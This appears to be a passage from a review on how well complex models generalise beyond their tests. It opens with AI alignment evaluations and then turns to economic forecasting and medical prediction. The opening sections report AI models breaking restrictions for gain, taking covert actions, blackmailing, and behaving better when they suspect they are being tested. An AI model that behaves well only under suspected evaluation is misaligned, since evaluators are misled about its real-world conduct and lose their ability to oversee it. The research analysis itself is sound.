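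Health advice and programming are very different subjects, but the rewarded traits are close to what the tests measure. A model may be showing the same disposition when it admits it can't verify a medical study and when it admits a program doesn't work. Jagadeesh and colleagues accept this and treat it as part of their hypothesis that a few broad traits underlie much of aligned behaviour. If they are right, the transfer is real and useful. The tests still give little information about failures unrelated to any of the fifteen rewarded traits.

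The new model also refused more often than the baseline on the alignment tests, in 23.9% of responses compared with 13.2%. The extra refusals don't account for the improvement, because the new model still scored higher on 19 of 20 tests when neither model refused.

Smaller experiments have left one kind of case out of training and then tested on it. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026), a model given safety training on one type of task had no recorded violations in 48 attempts at that task. On a type absent from training, it still broke its restrictions for gain in 27.4% of 62 attempts, compared with 45.2% for a model trained on the same task without safety training. The safety training clearly helped on the new type, but testing only on the trained type would have greatly overstated how much.

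*Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) found that training improved safety even on categories of harm that were filtered out of the training data. It also compared constitutions written from different ethical perspectives, and found that their ranking on tests that resembled the training data could differ from their ranking on tests that resembled it less. A developer who chooses a constitution using tests that resemble the training data may therefore choose the wrong one.

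### Training methods found by automated researchers

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* that they had used AI agents to search for alignment training methods. For each of ten failures, such as deception or flattery, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed methods and tried them on a small open model. A separate program scored each trained model on three to five benchmarks, and the agents tried to raise the combined score. The agents never saw an additional benchmark, which was more similar to the others in some cases than in others.

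| Failure | Benchmarks that guided the search | Hidden benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Power seeking | MACHIAVELLI (a set of text-adventure games) and InstrumentalEval | Other games from MACHIAVELLI |
| Privacy violation | ConfAIde, PrivaCI-Bench and PrivacyLens | The part of PrivaCI-Bench on European data-protection law |
| Deception | Three parts of MASK | DeceptionBench, a separate dataset |
| Prompt injection | Open-Prompt-Injection and Tensor Trust | InjecAgent, in which the model uses tools |

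The top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures, but some of these successes are stronger evidence of generalisation than others. Testing a method on more games from the same collection is roughly like testing Fomin's detectors on familiar datasets, whereas InjecAgent changes both the dataset and the format. The variety of the search benchmarks also mattered, since agents that worked on only one benchmark found no methods that generalised.

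Chen and colleagues used the hidden benchmark to choose among the leading methods, so they kept a further test, Petri, for the end. In this audit, one language model invents scenarios, converses with the model under test and looks for the failure. The chosen methods reduced failures for almost every combination of failure type and conversation length. Petri's scenarios were new, but its instructions targeted the same behaviour that the benchmarks measure. The audit therefore shows that the methods transfer to new situations, but it does not test whether a method aimed at one failure would reduce another.

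In a last experiment, agents built on Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version's alignment score on Petri had reached 65%, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. The agents were optimising the Petri score itself, so the 65% is the least independent figure in the study, though it concerns by far the most capable model.

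### Evaluation awareness

Nearly all of these tests, however far they lie from the training data, differ from ordinary use in that somebody built them as tests. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) defines evaluation awareness as a model's capability to tell evaluation from deployment. In a forum post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) distinguishes it from evaluation invariance, the extent to which a model behaves the same whether or not it believes it is being tested. Even if a model recognises every test, this does not distort the results if its behaviour is invariant.

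When behaviour does depend on that belief, awareness can imitate generalisation. Let a be the share of test cases that the model takes for tests, and b the share of real cases that it takes for tests. Let m₁ be its rate of misbehaviour when it believes it is being tested and m₀ its rate otherwise. Then

$$R_P = a\,m_1+(1-a)\,m_0 \qquad R_Q = b\,m_1+(1-b)\,m_0$$

and the gap between use and test is

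$$R_Q-R_P=(a-b)(m_0-m_1)$$

Suppose that the model misbehaves in 20% of cases when it doesn't suspect a test and never when it does, and that it never mistakes real use for a test. If training raises a, the share of test cases in which the model suspects a test, from 0.2 to 0.8, the measured rate of misbehaviour falls from 16% to 4%, while the rate in real use stays at 20%. The measured rate would fall on any test the model had learned to recognise, however little its subject resembled the training data. An evaluator who added more varied tests would see the improvement each time and mistake it for broad transfer.

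*EvalDetectBench* reports that, according to Anthropic's system card, Claude Sonnet 4.5's openly stated awareness of being evaluated rose from 20% to 80% during training. The model's blackmail rate fell almost to zero after training on honeypots, and evaluation awareness may explain part of that fall.

In 2025, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and OpenAI gave OpenAI's o3 anti-scheming training, which taught it to reason from written principles against covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or deliberately underperforming. On 26 evaluations chosen to lie far from the training data, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. However, the model's written reasoning often mentioned that it was probably being tested. The researchers found causal evidence that this belief made covert actions rarer, so they could not rule out that it produced part of the reduction.

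Counting such remarks is not enough to measure awareness. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied six open models using a probe derived from 16 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt announced a real user and the other an AI evaluator. When the probe was used to separate real chats from questions in an honesty benchmark, its AUC at the best layer was above 0.7 for every model. Yet a judge model found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's responses to the benchmark, and the probe's scores barely correlated with the judge's. Real chats and benchmark questions also differ in style, so part of the AUC may reflect format, as it may for detectors of harmful prompts. Even so, the absence of remarks about being tested is weak evidence that a model is unaware of the test.

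A more direct remedy is to test on material from real use. Sixteen of Jagadeesh and colleagues' 53 tests drew on real production data, which should look less like a test. The model with the rewarded traits did better on 14 of them, so awareness of artificial tests can't easily explain the whole improvement. But the average gain was 3.6 points on these 16 tests, which implies about 11.5 points on the other 37. Awareness may not be the cause of this difference, because the tests also differ in difficulty and in what they measure. The 3.6-point gain is still more relevant for predicting behaviour in ordinary use.

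As another precaution in their work on larger models, Chen and colleagues rejected any training method that increased evaluation awareness. OpenAI's midtraining experiment did not control for evaluation awareness.

### What developers disclose

Outsiders can discount a score on a test that resembles the training data only if the developer says what the model trained on. Kutasov and colleagues state that Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 are the only released Claude models trained on scenarios like the honeypots. A reader can therefore give little weight to Sonnet 4.5's near-zero blackmail rate and more to Opus 4.5's. The disclosure covers one family of tests, which Kutasov and colleagues also used to guide their later training methods.

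Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as one limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. In November, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, two versions of one model with different safeguards. Outputs from both expressed suspicion of being tested more often than those of any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

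cheema also describes a measurement in the Mythos 5.2 system card that doesn't depend on what the model writes. An investigator with access to the model's internal signals reviewed transcripts of automated audits, and a judge scored whether awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice. The judge found that it had in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of awareness's effect on the model's behaviour. The 43% is evidence about a in the notation above, but correcting the audit results would also require m₀ − m₁.

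## Complex forecasting models against simple baselines in economics and business

Economic forecasters have compared complex models with simple baselines for longer than most other modellers have. New outcomes arrive every month, and the usual baselines, such as "no change" or the historical mean, take almost no computation.

### The first forecasting competitions

In 1979, Spyros Makridakis and Michèle Hibon presented the Royal Statistical Society with a comparison of forecasting methods on 111 time series. Many of the statisticians who discussed it favoured ARIMA models, which predict a series from a weighted combination of its past values and past forecast errors. An analyst has to choose the form of an ARIMA model separately for each series. Simpler methods turned out to be more accurate. One of them, exponential smoothing, has a single parameter α between 0 and 1 and updates its forecast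 f after each new value y:

$$f_{t+1}=\alpha\,y_t+(1-\alpha)\,f_t$$

Hyndman's *A brief history of time series forecasting competitions* describes the hostile discussion that followed. Maurice Priestley insisted that accuracy depended on identifying the model that a series follows. Chris Chatfield questioned the analysts' skill, writing that "these authors are more at home with simple procedures than with Box-Jenkins", the standard method for choosing an ARIMA model.

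Makridakis and Hibon answered the charge of incompetence by letting anyone submit forecasts to their next study, the M-competition, which used 1,001 series and appeared in 1982. It largely confirmed the earlier results. Complex methods were not necessarily more accurate than simple ones, and averages of several methods did better than the methods they combined. The ranking also depended on the measure of error and on how far ahead the forecasts went. According to Makridakis, Hyndman and Petropoulos (2020), simple models beat ARIMA again in the second competition. Paul Newbold objected to the format because he thought a single competition could not settle so complex an issue, according to *M1 competition*, a page by MOFC, the centre that now runs the contests.

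The third competition, M3, used 3,003 series, each with at most 126 observations. Makridakis and Hibon again concluded that complexity didn't help, but Hyndman points out that the two best methods did not look simple. One was a commercial program that chose between exponential smoothing and ARIMA for each series. The other, called Theta, had a complicated description, but Hyndman and Billah showed in 2003 that it amounted to averaging a straight-line trend with a form of exponential smoothing. The only neural network in M3 did relatively poorly. A follow-up in 2006 received more than 60 algorithms for forecasting 111 of the M3 series, and none beat the original contestants.

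### Exchange rates and "no change"

Economists of the 1970s had several theories of exchange rates, and equations based on them fitted past data reasonably well. Meese and Rogoff (1983), in *Empirical Exchange Rate Models of the Seventies*, tested three of these models, all special cases of

$$s=a_0+a_1(m-m^*)+a_2(y-y^*)+a_3(r-r^*)+a_4(\pi-\pi^*)+a_5T+a_6T^*+u$$

Here s is the logarithm of the dollar price of a foreign currency, m is the logarithm of the money supply, y is the logarithm of real income, r is the short-term interest rate, π is expected inflation, T is the cumulative trade balance, and u is the error term. Stars mark the foreign country's variables.

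Meese and Rogoff used data from March 1973 to June 1981. They forecast one to twelve months ahead from a rolling origin, which started in November 1976 and moved forward a month at a time. The baseline was a random walk, whose forecast is today's exchange rate. Meese and Rogoff gave the models the true future money supplies and interest rates, which a real forecaster would have had to predict. They deliberately allowed this leakage so that, if the models did worse than the random walk, badly forecast inputs could not be the reason.

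None of the models in their main comparison had a lower root-mean-square error than the random walk for any currency or forecasting distance. The table gives the errors at twelve months, approximately in per cent, for versions of the three models that used price levels in place of the money supply. (Meese and Rogoff tried these because the usual equations for money demand had broken down.)

| Exchange rate | Random walk | Frenkel–Bilson | Dornbusch–Frankel | Hooper–Morton |
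|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar/mark | 12.98 | 15.25 | 16.89 | 17.52 |
| Dollar/yen | 18.31 | 21.80 | 20.55 | 20.65 |
| Dollar/pound | 9.96 | 12.51 | 12.28 | 14.77 |
| Trade-weighted dollar | 8.65 | 10.48 | 9.52 | 9.45 |

The models' errors were between 9% and 48% larger than the random walk's. When Meese and Rogoff used the past year's inflation as the measure of expected inflation, the models beat the random walk in a few scattered cases. For example, the Hooper–Morton model did 2% better at forecasting the trade-weighted dollar twelve months ahead. The models never beat the random walk when other measures of the money supply were used. The random walk was also a poor forecaster, with typical errors of 9% to 18% over a year, but the models were generally worse.

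### Predicting the stock market

The equity premium is the return on the stock market minus the short-term interest rate. By the early 2000s, many economists believed that dividends, interest rates and other variables predicted it. Welch and Goyal (2007), in *A Comprehensive Look at The Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, re-examined these variables using the same methods and data through 2005. Their baseline was the average premium up to the date of each forecast. The out-of-sample R² below is the proportional reduction in squared error relative to that baseline, adjusted downwards for the number of predictors. The annual forecasts start 20 years into each variable's data.

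| Predictor | R² within the sample | R² out of sample |
|---|---|---|
| Dividend–price ratio | 0.49% | −2.06% |
| Book-to-market ratio | 3.20% | −1.72% |
| Investment–capital ratio | 6.63% | −1.77% |
| Net share issues relative to market value | 8.15% | −5.07% |
| Shares as a proportion of all new securities | 9.15% | 2.04% |
| "Kitchen sink" regression on nearly all the variables | 13.81% | −139.03% |

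The regression that fit the past best made by far the worst forecasts. Its root-mean-square error was about 6 percentage points a year higher than the historical average's. A procedure that switched each year to whichever combination of variables had forecast best so far also did worse than the historical average, with a score of −22.50%.

One variable, which measures how far consumption departs from its usual relation to wealth and income, seemed to do much better than the rest, with an out-of-sample R² of 16.78%. But its creators had estimated that relation from the whole sample, including years after each forecast. When Welch and Goyal re-estimated it with only the data available at the time, the R² fell to −4.33%. Using the whole sample was the same error as selecting features before splitting the data.

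John Campbell and Samuel Thompson replied in *Predicting the Equity Premium Out of Sample* that variables with significant predictive power within the sample generally beat the historical average once the forecaster imposes sensible restrictions, such as not allowing the forecast premium to be negative.

Goyal, Welch and Zafirov (2024), in *A Comprehensive 2022 Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, tested 29 variables proposed in 26 later papers, using data to the end of 2021. More than a third were no longer significant even within the sample, which included the periods that had suggested them. Half of the others did poorly out of sample. A table for an earlier version of the study, Welch, Goyal and Zafirov's *A Comprehensive Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction II*, lists 54 tests of the old and new variables, and the out-of-sample R²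 is negative in 38 of them. A few variables still look useful. Accruals, the part of company earnings not yet received in cash, had an out-of-sample R² of about 17% in one annual test and 12% in another. But the proportion of new securities issued as shares, the only one of the annual predictors above that had succeeded for Welch and Goyal, had a negative out-of-sample R² in both of its new tests. That is a reason for caution about the variables that still look useful, since with so many candidates a few would succeed by luck.

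### How much signal a regression needs

A regression can lose to the mean even if all its predictors matter, because it has to estimate their coefficients. Suppose that the outcome has variance 1 and that k predictors would explain a share R² of it if their coefficients were known. The remaining noise has variance 1 − R². As explained earlier, each coefficient estimated from n observations adds about 1/n of the noise variance to the error on new cases, so

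$$\text{error of the regression}\approx(1-R^2)\left(1+\frac{k}{n}\right)\qquad \text{error of the mean}\approx 1$$

(Estimating the mean itself adds about 1/n to the error of both, which hardly affects the comparison.) The regression has the lower error when

$$(1-R^2)\,\frac{n+k}{n}<1 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad R^2>\frac{k}{n+k}$$

With 10 predictors and 60 observations, the true R² has to exceed about 10/70, or 14%, for a regression to predict new data better than the sample mean does. If the predictors are normally distributed, the exact threshold is k/(n − 2), where k is the number of predictors and n is the number of observations. This gives 17%, so the approximation understates the R² the regression needs.

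Few economic relationships are that strong. Laguerre (2026), in *Is sophistication a panacea?*, notes that R² for predicting returns rarely exceeds 5%. At a true R² of 5%, a regression with ten predictors needs 190 observations to match the simple baseline. At 1% it needs 990, which is more than 80 years of monthly data. The kitchen-sink regression began with about a dozen predictors and 20 annual observations, so it needed a true R² of about 38% to match the baseline.

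A model that forecasts worse than the historical mean may still have relevant predictors, so formal tests of forecast accuracy have to distinguish poor forecasts from irrelevant predictors. Meese and Rogoff made the same point about exchange rates. A random walk may be only approximately right, but it has no parameters to estimate, and imposing an approximately correct restriction tends to improve forecasts. Campbell and Thompson's restrictions also help because they limit the damage from a badly estimated coefficient without using any data.

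Estimation error doesn't fully explain the models' poor forecasts. In a companion study, *The Out-of-Sample Failure of Empirical Exchange Rate Models*, Meese and Rogoff took the main coefficients from economic theory and earlier research, which left only the constant to estimate. They tried a grid of plausible coefficient values, and none beat the random walk when forecasting less than twelve months ahead.

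### Changes in the process being forecast

More data can't help a model whose coefficients have gone out of date. Take a single predictor with variance 1 whose true coefficient was β in the training period, with β positive, and is β′ in the forecast period. Assume so much training data that the modeller knows β exactly. Apart from noise, the squared error of the regression is (β′ − β)² and that of the mean is β′². The regression is better only if

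$$(\beta'-\beta)^2<\beta'^2 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \beta'>\frac{\beta}{2}$$

If the relationship loses more than half its strength, a forecaster who ignores the predictor will do better than one who uses the old coefficient, β. Shrinking the forecast towards the mean gives some protection. A forecast that uses half the old coefficient is still more accurate than one that ignores the predictor, as long as the new coefficient, β′, stays above β/4.

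Welch and Goyal found signs of such changes. Critics had argued that out-of-sample tests waste data and so reject good models. If too little data had caused the models to fail, their forecasts should have been poor at first and improved as the sample grew. Instead, the forecasts got worse over time. The book-to-market ratio predicted well until the oil shock of 1973 to 1975, but its out-of-sample R² over the 30 years to 2005 was −29%.

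Some simple rules also recover from change faster. Suppose that a series with 60 months of history jumps to a new level and stays there. The "no change" forecast is wrong once, but a year later an average of the whole history still misses the new level by 60/72 of the jump, or 83%. For stock returns, the historical average is the stronger baseline, because returns are mostly noise and last month's return is a very unreliable forecast of the next. A forecaster has to choose a baseline that suits the series, and beating only a badly chosen one is weak evidence for a complex model.

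### Why averages of forecasts do well

Paul Newbold and Clive Granger had already found in 1974, using 106 series, that combining forecasts improved accuracy. Hyndman quotes one discussant who called the combined methods "non-starters". Priestley objected that combining should help only if the ARIMA model was inadequate. His logic was right, but real series rarely follow any model a forecaster would write down.

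The gain comes from errors that partly cancel. If m forecasts have no systematic bias, the same error variance s² and a correlation of r between each pair of errors, the error variance of their average is

$$s^2\,\frac{1+(m-1)r}{m}$$

Averaging five equally accurate forecasts whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 gives 16% less squared error than using any one of them. Adding a less accurate forecast can also help. If one forecast's typical error is 1, another's is 1.2 and the correlation between their errors is 0.6, the squared error of their average is (1 + 1.44 + 1.44)/4 = 0.97, slightly below the better forecast's 1.

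Unequal weights would in principle do even better than equal ones, but the forecaster has to estimate them, whereas equal weights require no estimation. Estimating the weights brings back the problem described in the last two subsections. When Meese and Rogoff combined all seven of their exchange-rate forecasts using estimated weights, the result never improved on the random walk.

### M4, M5 and M6

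The later M competitions gave complex models much more data, with 100,000 time series in M4 (2018). The organisers reported that none of the six M4 entries using machine learning alone was as accurate as the main benchmark, an equally weighted average of forecasts from three exponential smoothing methods. Only one beat a seasonally adjusted "no change" forecast.

The winner, by Slawek Smyl of Uber, was about 10% more accurate than the benchmark average. It used exponential smoothing to estimate the level and seasonal pattern of each series, and a neural network trained across many series to predict what remained. Each series had few enough parameters of its own to estimate from its short history, while the network's many parameters were estimated from thousands of series. In terms of k/(n + k), sharing the network made n large enough for a large k. The second-placed entry also learned across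 series, but it learned how to weight the forecasts of mostly standard statistical methods. Twelve of the 17 most accurate methods were combinations of other methods.

In the M5 forecasting competition in 2020, teams predicted 28 days of sales for 3,049 Walmart products in ten stores. The best benchmark applied exponential smoothing to each product in each store and added up those forecasts to predict sales for larger units. Of about 5,500 teams, 7.5% beat it. The winner's error was 22% lower than the benchmark's. Nearly all the leading teams used LightGBM, a program for gradient-boosted trees, which are hundreds of small decision trees built in sequence, each fitted to the errors left by those before it.

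The data suited boosted trees. Sales of products in the same shops respond similarly to weekends, holidays and price cuts, so one model could learn these effects from more than five years of daily sales data for thousands of products. Exponential smoothing uses only the past sales of one product, so it can't account for an upcoming promotion. Trees also easily handle interactions, such as a holiday that affects sales of only some foods, and the many days on which a product sells nothing. Even so, the winner averaged several LightGBM models with equal weights.

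The 7.5% share of teams that beat the best benchmark partly reflects who enters an open online contest, so it understates a skilled team's chance of doing so. The winner's 22% improvement over that benchmark probably overstates the gain a skilled team could expect, because the best of 5,500 scores owes something to luck. All the test sales also came from one retailer in the same four weeks, so the thousands of series are far from independent.

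M6 returned to financial markets, where the signal is much weaker. Before each of twelve successive four-week periods, starting in March 2022, teams forecast how 100 shares and funds would rank by return. They gave the probability that each asset would finish in each fifth of the ranking. The benchmark gave every fifth a probability of 20%. Fewer than a quarter of the 163 teams beat it over the full year, and the best team's score was only about 2% better. This small advantage could not have come from leakage, because the outcomes did not exist when the teams submitted their forecasts.

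### The dispute over the "virtue of complexity"

Kelly, Malamud and Zhou (2024) argued in *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction* that models such as a regression with 12,000 predictors and 12 observations can work, and that simple models severely understate how predictable returns are. The formula k/(n + k) seems to rule out such a regression, since its true R² would have to exceed 99.9%.

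The formula applies to ordinary least squares, which needs fewer predictors than observations. When there are more, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the training data perfectly, and the modeller needs a rule for choosing one. Ridge regression minimises

$$\sum_{t}(r_{t+1}-b\cdot z_t)^2+\lambda\sum_{j}b_j^2$$

where r is the return, z the list of predictors, b their coefficients and λ a penalty on large coefficients. As λ approaches zero, the result is "ridgeless" regression, which fits the data perfectly with the smallest coefficients that can do so. Adding predictors beyond the number of observations provides more ways to fit the data with small coefficients, so the forecasts can become less erratic. The extra predictors can also approximate a complicated true relationship more closely. Kelly and colleagues concluded that the performance of an investment strategy generally rises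 with the number of predictors. According to *Overparametrized models with posterior drift* (2025), the benefits in their work run out at about ten predictors per observation in theory and fifty in the data.

They judged performance mainly by the Sharpe ratio, an investment's average return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of that return. Their strategy invests in proportion to the forecast, so multiplying every forecast by ten leaves the Sharpe ratio unchanged but can make the squared error much larger. A strategy may therefore earn money even when its forecasts have negative skill.

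Kelly and colleagues started from 15 variables, 14 from Welch and Goyal plus the previous month's return. They turned these into as many as 12,000 "random features", sines and cosines of randomly weighted sums of the variables. For each forecast, the model learned from only the previous twelve months of data, yet it timed the US stock market profitably and tended to reduce its holdings before recessions.

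Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, argued that the model had learned almost nothing from those twelve months. Its forecast is a weighted sum of the twelve returns in the training window. With thousands of random features, the weights depend on how similar the current values of the 15 variables, x, are to their values k months ago, as measured by

$$\exp\left(-\tfrac{\gamma^2}{2}\lVert x_t-x_{t-k}\rVert^2\right)$$

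with γ equal to 2. Most of the variables change slowly, so the most recent months are nearly always the most similar and get the largest weights. Buying after recent gains is a momentum strategy. When the variables fluctuate more, all the past months look less similar and the weights shrink, so the strategy also takes smaller positions in volatile times. Nagel imitated both effects with a rule that has no fitted coefficients:

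$$\hat r_{t+1}=\frac{0.05}{\hat\sigma_x^2}\sum_{k=0}^{11}\frac{12-k}{78}\,r_{t-k}$$

where σ̂²ₓ is the average variance of the 15 variables over the past year. He compared the two strategies by their information ratios, which measure average return beyond what market movements explain, divided by its standard deviation.

| Data | 12,000 random features | Nagel's simple rule |
|---|---|---|
| Actual returns and variables | 0.255 | 0.388 |
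| Returns altered so that gains tend to reverse | −0.193 | −0.432 |
| Variables rebuilt with the signs of their monthly shocks flipped at random | 0.228 | 0.388 |

In the second row, a model that learned from its data should have stopped buying after gains, but the random-feature model continued to do so and lost money. Although the loss fell just short of the usual standard of statistical significance, the model showed no sign of adapting. In the third row, Nagel destroyed most of the information in the variables but preserved their persistence and volatility, and the strategy did almost as well as before. In the original data, controlling for the simple rule removed about two-thirds of the complex strategy's excess return, and the rest was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Both strategies made nearly all their gains before 1980.

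Ordinary regression also forecasts returns as a weighted sum of past returns, so this form proves nothing by itself. Nagel's argument depends on the length of the training window. With decades of data, the method would find earlier periods that resembled the present and average the returns that followed them, which is a sensible way to learn. But a 12-month window contains hardly any such periods apart from the last few months. Nagel found the same momentum pattern with windows of five and ten years. He does not dispute that complex models can be useful, and he finds related work on individual stocks more convincing because its results improved when the window grew from 12 to 360 months.

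Other critics disputed different parts of the evidence. *Wall Street Is Too Complex to Be Left to Humans*, a Bloomberg opinion column (Brown, 2025), mentions at least six papers challenging the findings. Nagel summarises several of them. Berk objected that the published Sharpe ratios are averages over 1,000 random draws of the features, which no investor could have earned. When Buncic averaged the forecasts over the draws before measuring performance, the advantage of complexity disappeared.

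Kelly and Malamud (2025), in *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity*, answered that the challenges have little bearing on the original theory or findings. They distinguish a model's nominal complexity, its number of parameters, from its effective complexity. This distinction matters for Buncic's result because they argue that an average of many small models with different random features is itself a complex model. The reply is fair, but it makes the claim that complexity helps harder to test, since a simple model that does well through averaging then also counts in favour of complexity.

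They also ran a placebo test, replacing the real variables with artificial ones that were equally persistent, and performance dropped. Nagel objects that the artificial variables had constant volatility, which removed the feature that produces volatility timing, so performance would also drop under his explanation. When he used artificial variables that kept the changing volatility, performance hardly fell. On the twelve-month results, the evidence favours Nagel.

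A different defence is that outcomes can be predictable even when forecasts of them are poor. *Limits To (Machine) Learning* (2025) uses ridge regressions with up to 20,000 random features to estimate a lower bound on the true predictability of outcomes. The calculation above supports the general idea, since forecasts do worse than predicting the mean whenever the true R² is below k/(n + k). Such a bound may interest economists who study how markets set prices, but investors can't profit from predictability if there are too few data to learn it.

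Laguerre works out when random-feature regression can beat a forecast of zero. For each penalty λ, the regression needs a minimum signal-to-noise ratio to win, and below a certain penalty it loses however strong the signal is. If the true coefficients have no favoured directions, it always loses. Otherwise, it can win with a large enough penalty, and weaker signals require larger penalties. These limits matter for the ridgeless regression that made the original results striking, because it has no explicit penalty. The signal must be stronger still when the relationship between predictors and returns changes after training. If the signal weakens, extra random features make the damage worse.

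Laguerre then used the theory to set a minimum penalty for forecasts of the equity premium. The resulting portfolios did considerably better than betting on short-term reversals. So complexity may have some value in predicting returns, but only when the penalty is large enough.

### Time-series foundation models

M4 and M5 showed the value of learning across series, and time-series foundation models apply this approach much more broadly. Developers train one large neural network on many series from many fields. The network can then make "zero-shot" forecasts, meaning that it forecasts a series that was not in its training data from that series' past values, without further training.

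These models now beat the simple baselines by wide margins on standard benchmarks. Amazon's 2025 technical report on its model Chronos-2 gives results on *fev-bench* (2025), a collection of 100 forecasting tasks. Chronos-2 reduced error by about 47% relative to a seasonal "no change" rule, while an ensemble of standard statistical methods reduced it by about 20%. Chronos-2's error was therefore roughly a third lower than the ensemble's. Amazon researchers built both the model and the benchmark, but other companies' models also reduced error by around 40% relative to the seasonal rule. Hyndman explained the failure of neural networks by noting that 126 observations are too few to fit one, but that explanation no longer applies when the network has learned from other series.

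The benchmark series are public, so a developer may have trained on them, in which case these scores are not out of sample. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) traced datasets through published studies and found several such overlaps. In one case, the makers of a benchmark had unknowingly included three test datasets on which the developers of TimesFM, UniTS and TTM had trained their models. The paper puts the resulting errors at "47% - 184% lower" than those of the best models without the overlap. An error can't fall by more than 100%, so the figures probably measure how much higher the other models' errors were, which would mean a reduction of 32% to 65%. Another study tested its models on an electricity dataset that all of them had been trained on.

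Removing the test series from the training data isn't always enough to prevent leakage. *TS-Arena* (2025) gives the example of a model trained on a city's bus ridership and tested on its metro ridership over the same dates. A storm or a festival affects both, so the bus data may reveal its effect on the metro. If departures from normal ridership on the two systems have a correlation of 0.7, the bus figures would account for 49% of the variance in the metro's departures. Someone forecasting in real time would have neither series for those dates. To prevent this, every training series has to end before the test period begins, whatever its subject.

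*fev-bench* relies on developers to report which of its datasets they trained on. Detecting this overlap automatically is even harder for numbers than for text. The benchmark distinguishes training on the earlier part of a series from exposure to the part the model must forecast. Either would undermine a claim to zero-shot forecasting, but only the second reveals the answers. If a developer reports an overlap, dropping the task for that model alone makes its average score incomparable with the others. Dropping it for every model keeps the scores comparable but shrinks the benchmark with each new model that has an overlap.

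Keeping the test data secret would solve part of the problem, but the organisers would have to limit the number of submissions, and researchers could not see which series their models fail on. *TS-Arena* instead runs a live contest in which models register their forecasts before the outcomes exist. This rules out both direct and indirect leakage, as it did in M6. The main drawback is delay, since slow-moving series may take months to produce enough outcomes, and developers may have replaced the models by then.

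## Complex models against simple baselines in medicine, biology and social prediction

Economic forecasters have standard baselines, but developers in other fields have often presented a model without comparing it with the simple rule that turned out to be its strongest competitor. Other researchers later made that comparison on new data.

### Google Flu Trends

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) estimate each week what share of visits to doctors are for influenza-like illness, but the figures typically appear two weeks late. Google built Google Flu Trends to remove this delay by estimating the current share from searches. Its engineers looked through 50 million search terms for those that best matched 1,152 past CDC figures. Many people admired the result as an example of what big data could do. But in February 2013, *Nature* reported that the system was predicting more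 than double the CDC's figure (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014, *The Parable of Google Flu*).

Google Flu Trends' estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from late August 2011. A simple forecast from the CDC's own delayed figures, adjusted for the time of year, had a mean absolute error of 0.311, compared with 0.486 for Google Flu Trends. Google's skill relative to that forecast was therefore 1 − 0.486/0.311, or −0.56. The searches did contain some information that the CDC figures lacked. A model that combined the two and corrected for Google's recent errors had an error of 0.232, for a skill of 0.25.

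The way Google chose search terms for Flu Trends was part of the problem. Flu rises every winter, and so do searches for anything else that people do in winter, so terms unrelated to flu could match the CDC figures. Google's engineers had to remove terms about high school basketball by hand. The shared season explains these matches better than chance alone. Even 50 million columns of random numbers would be unlikely to include one whose correlation with 1,152 independent values exceeded 0.2, but the seasonal CDC figures were far from independent. The first version of Flu Trends then missed the 2009 H1N1 pandemic, which did not follow the usual season.

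Lazer and colleagues suspect that changes to Google's search engine caused the later overestimates. Google announced in June 2011 that it was suggesting additional search terms, and in February 2012 that it was showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as fever. Both changes could increase searches about flu even if the number of flu cases stayed the same. Searches for flu treatments did closely track the system's errors, but Google never published the 45 terms it used, so outsiders could not confirm the explanation.

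### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that can cause organ failure, and patients do better if treatment starts early. Hundreds of US hospitals have used a sepsis warning model from Epic Systems, which makes hospital records software. The first version was a penalised logistic regression, which Epic developed and validated on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Epic's fact sheet gave an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, as reported in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*.

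Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis. The model's AUC was 0.63, which some news reports misread as the share of patients it classified correctly.

The natural baseline for a warning system is what clinicians notice without it. Wong told MedCity News (2021) that the model "only had minimal benefit above usual clinical practice", even though it raised alerts on nearly a fifth of patients. At that alert rate, about 60% of alerts would have been false even if the model had caught every case of sepsis.

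Epic and the Michigan researchers measured different things. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic defined sepsis by billing codes. The researchers did not call Epic's analysis wrong, but they thought billing codes alone were too imprecise to identify the condition or its timing. They also discarded scores from after a clinician had intervened. A model given the records of a patient already under treatment can score well by detecting the treatment, much as a model for hypertension can by detecting drugs used to treat it.

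The Michigan result also came from only one hospital system. In external tests elsewhere, the first version of the model had AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

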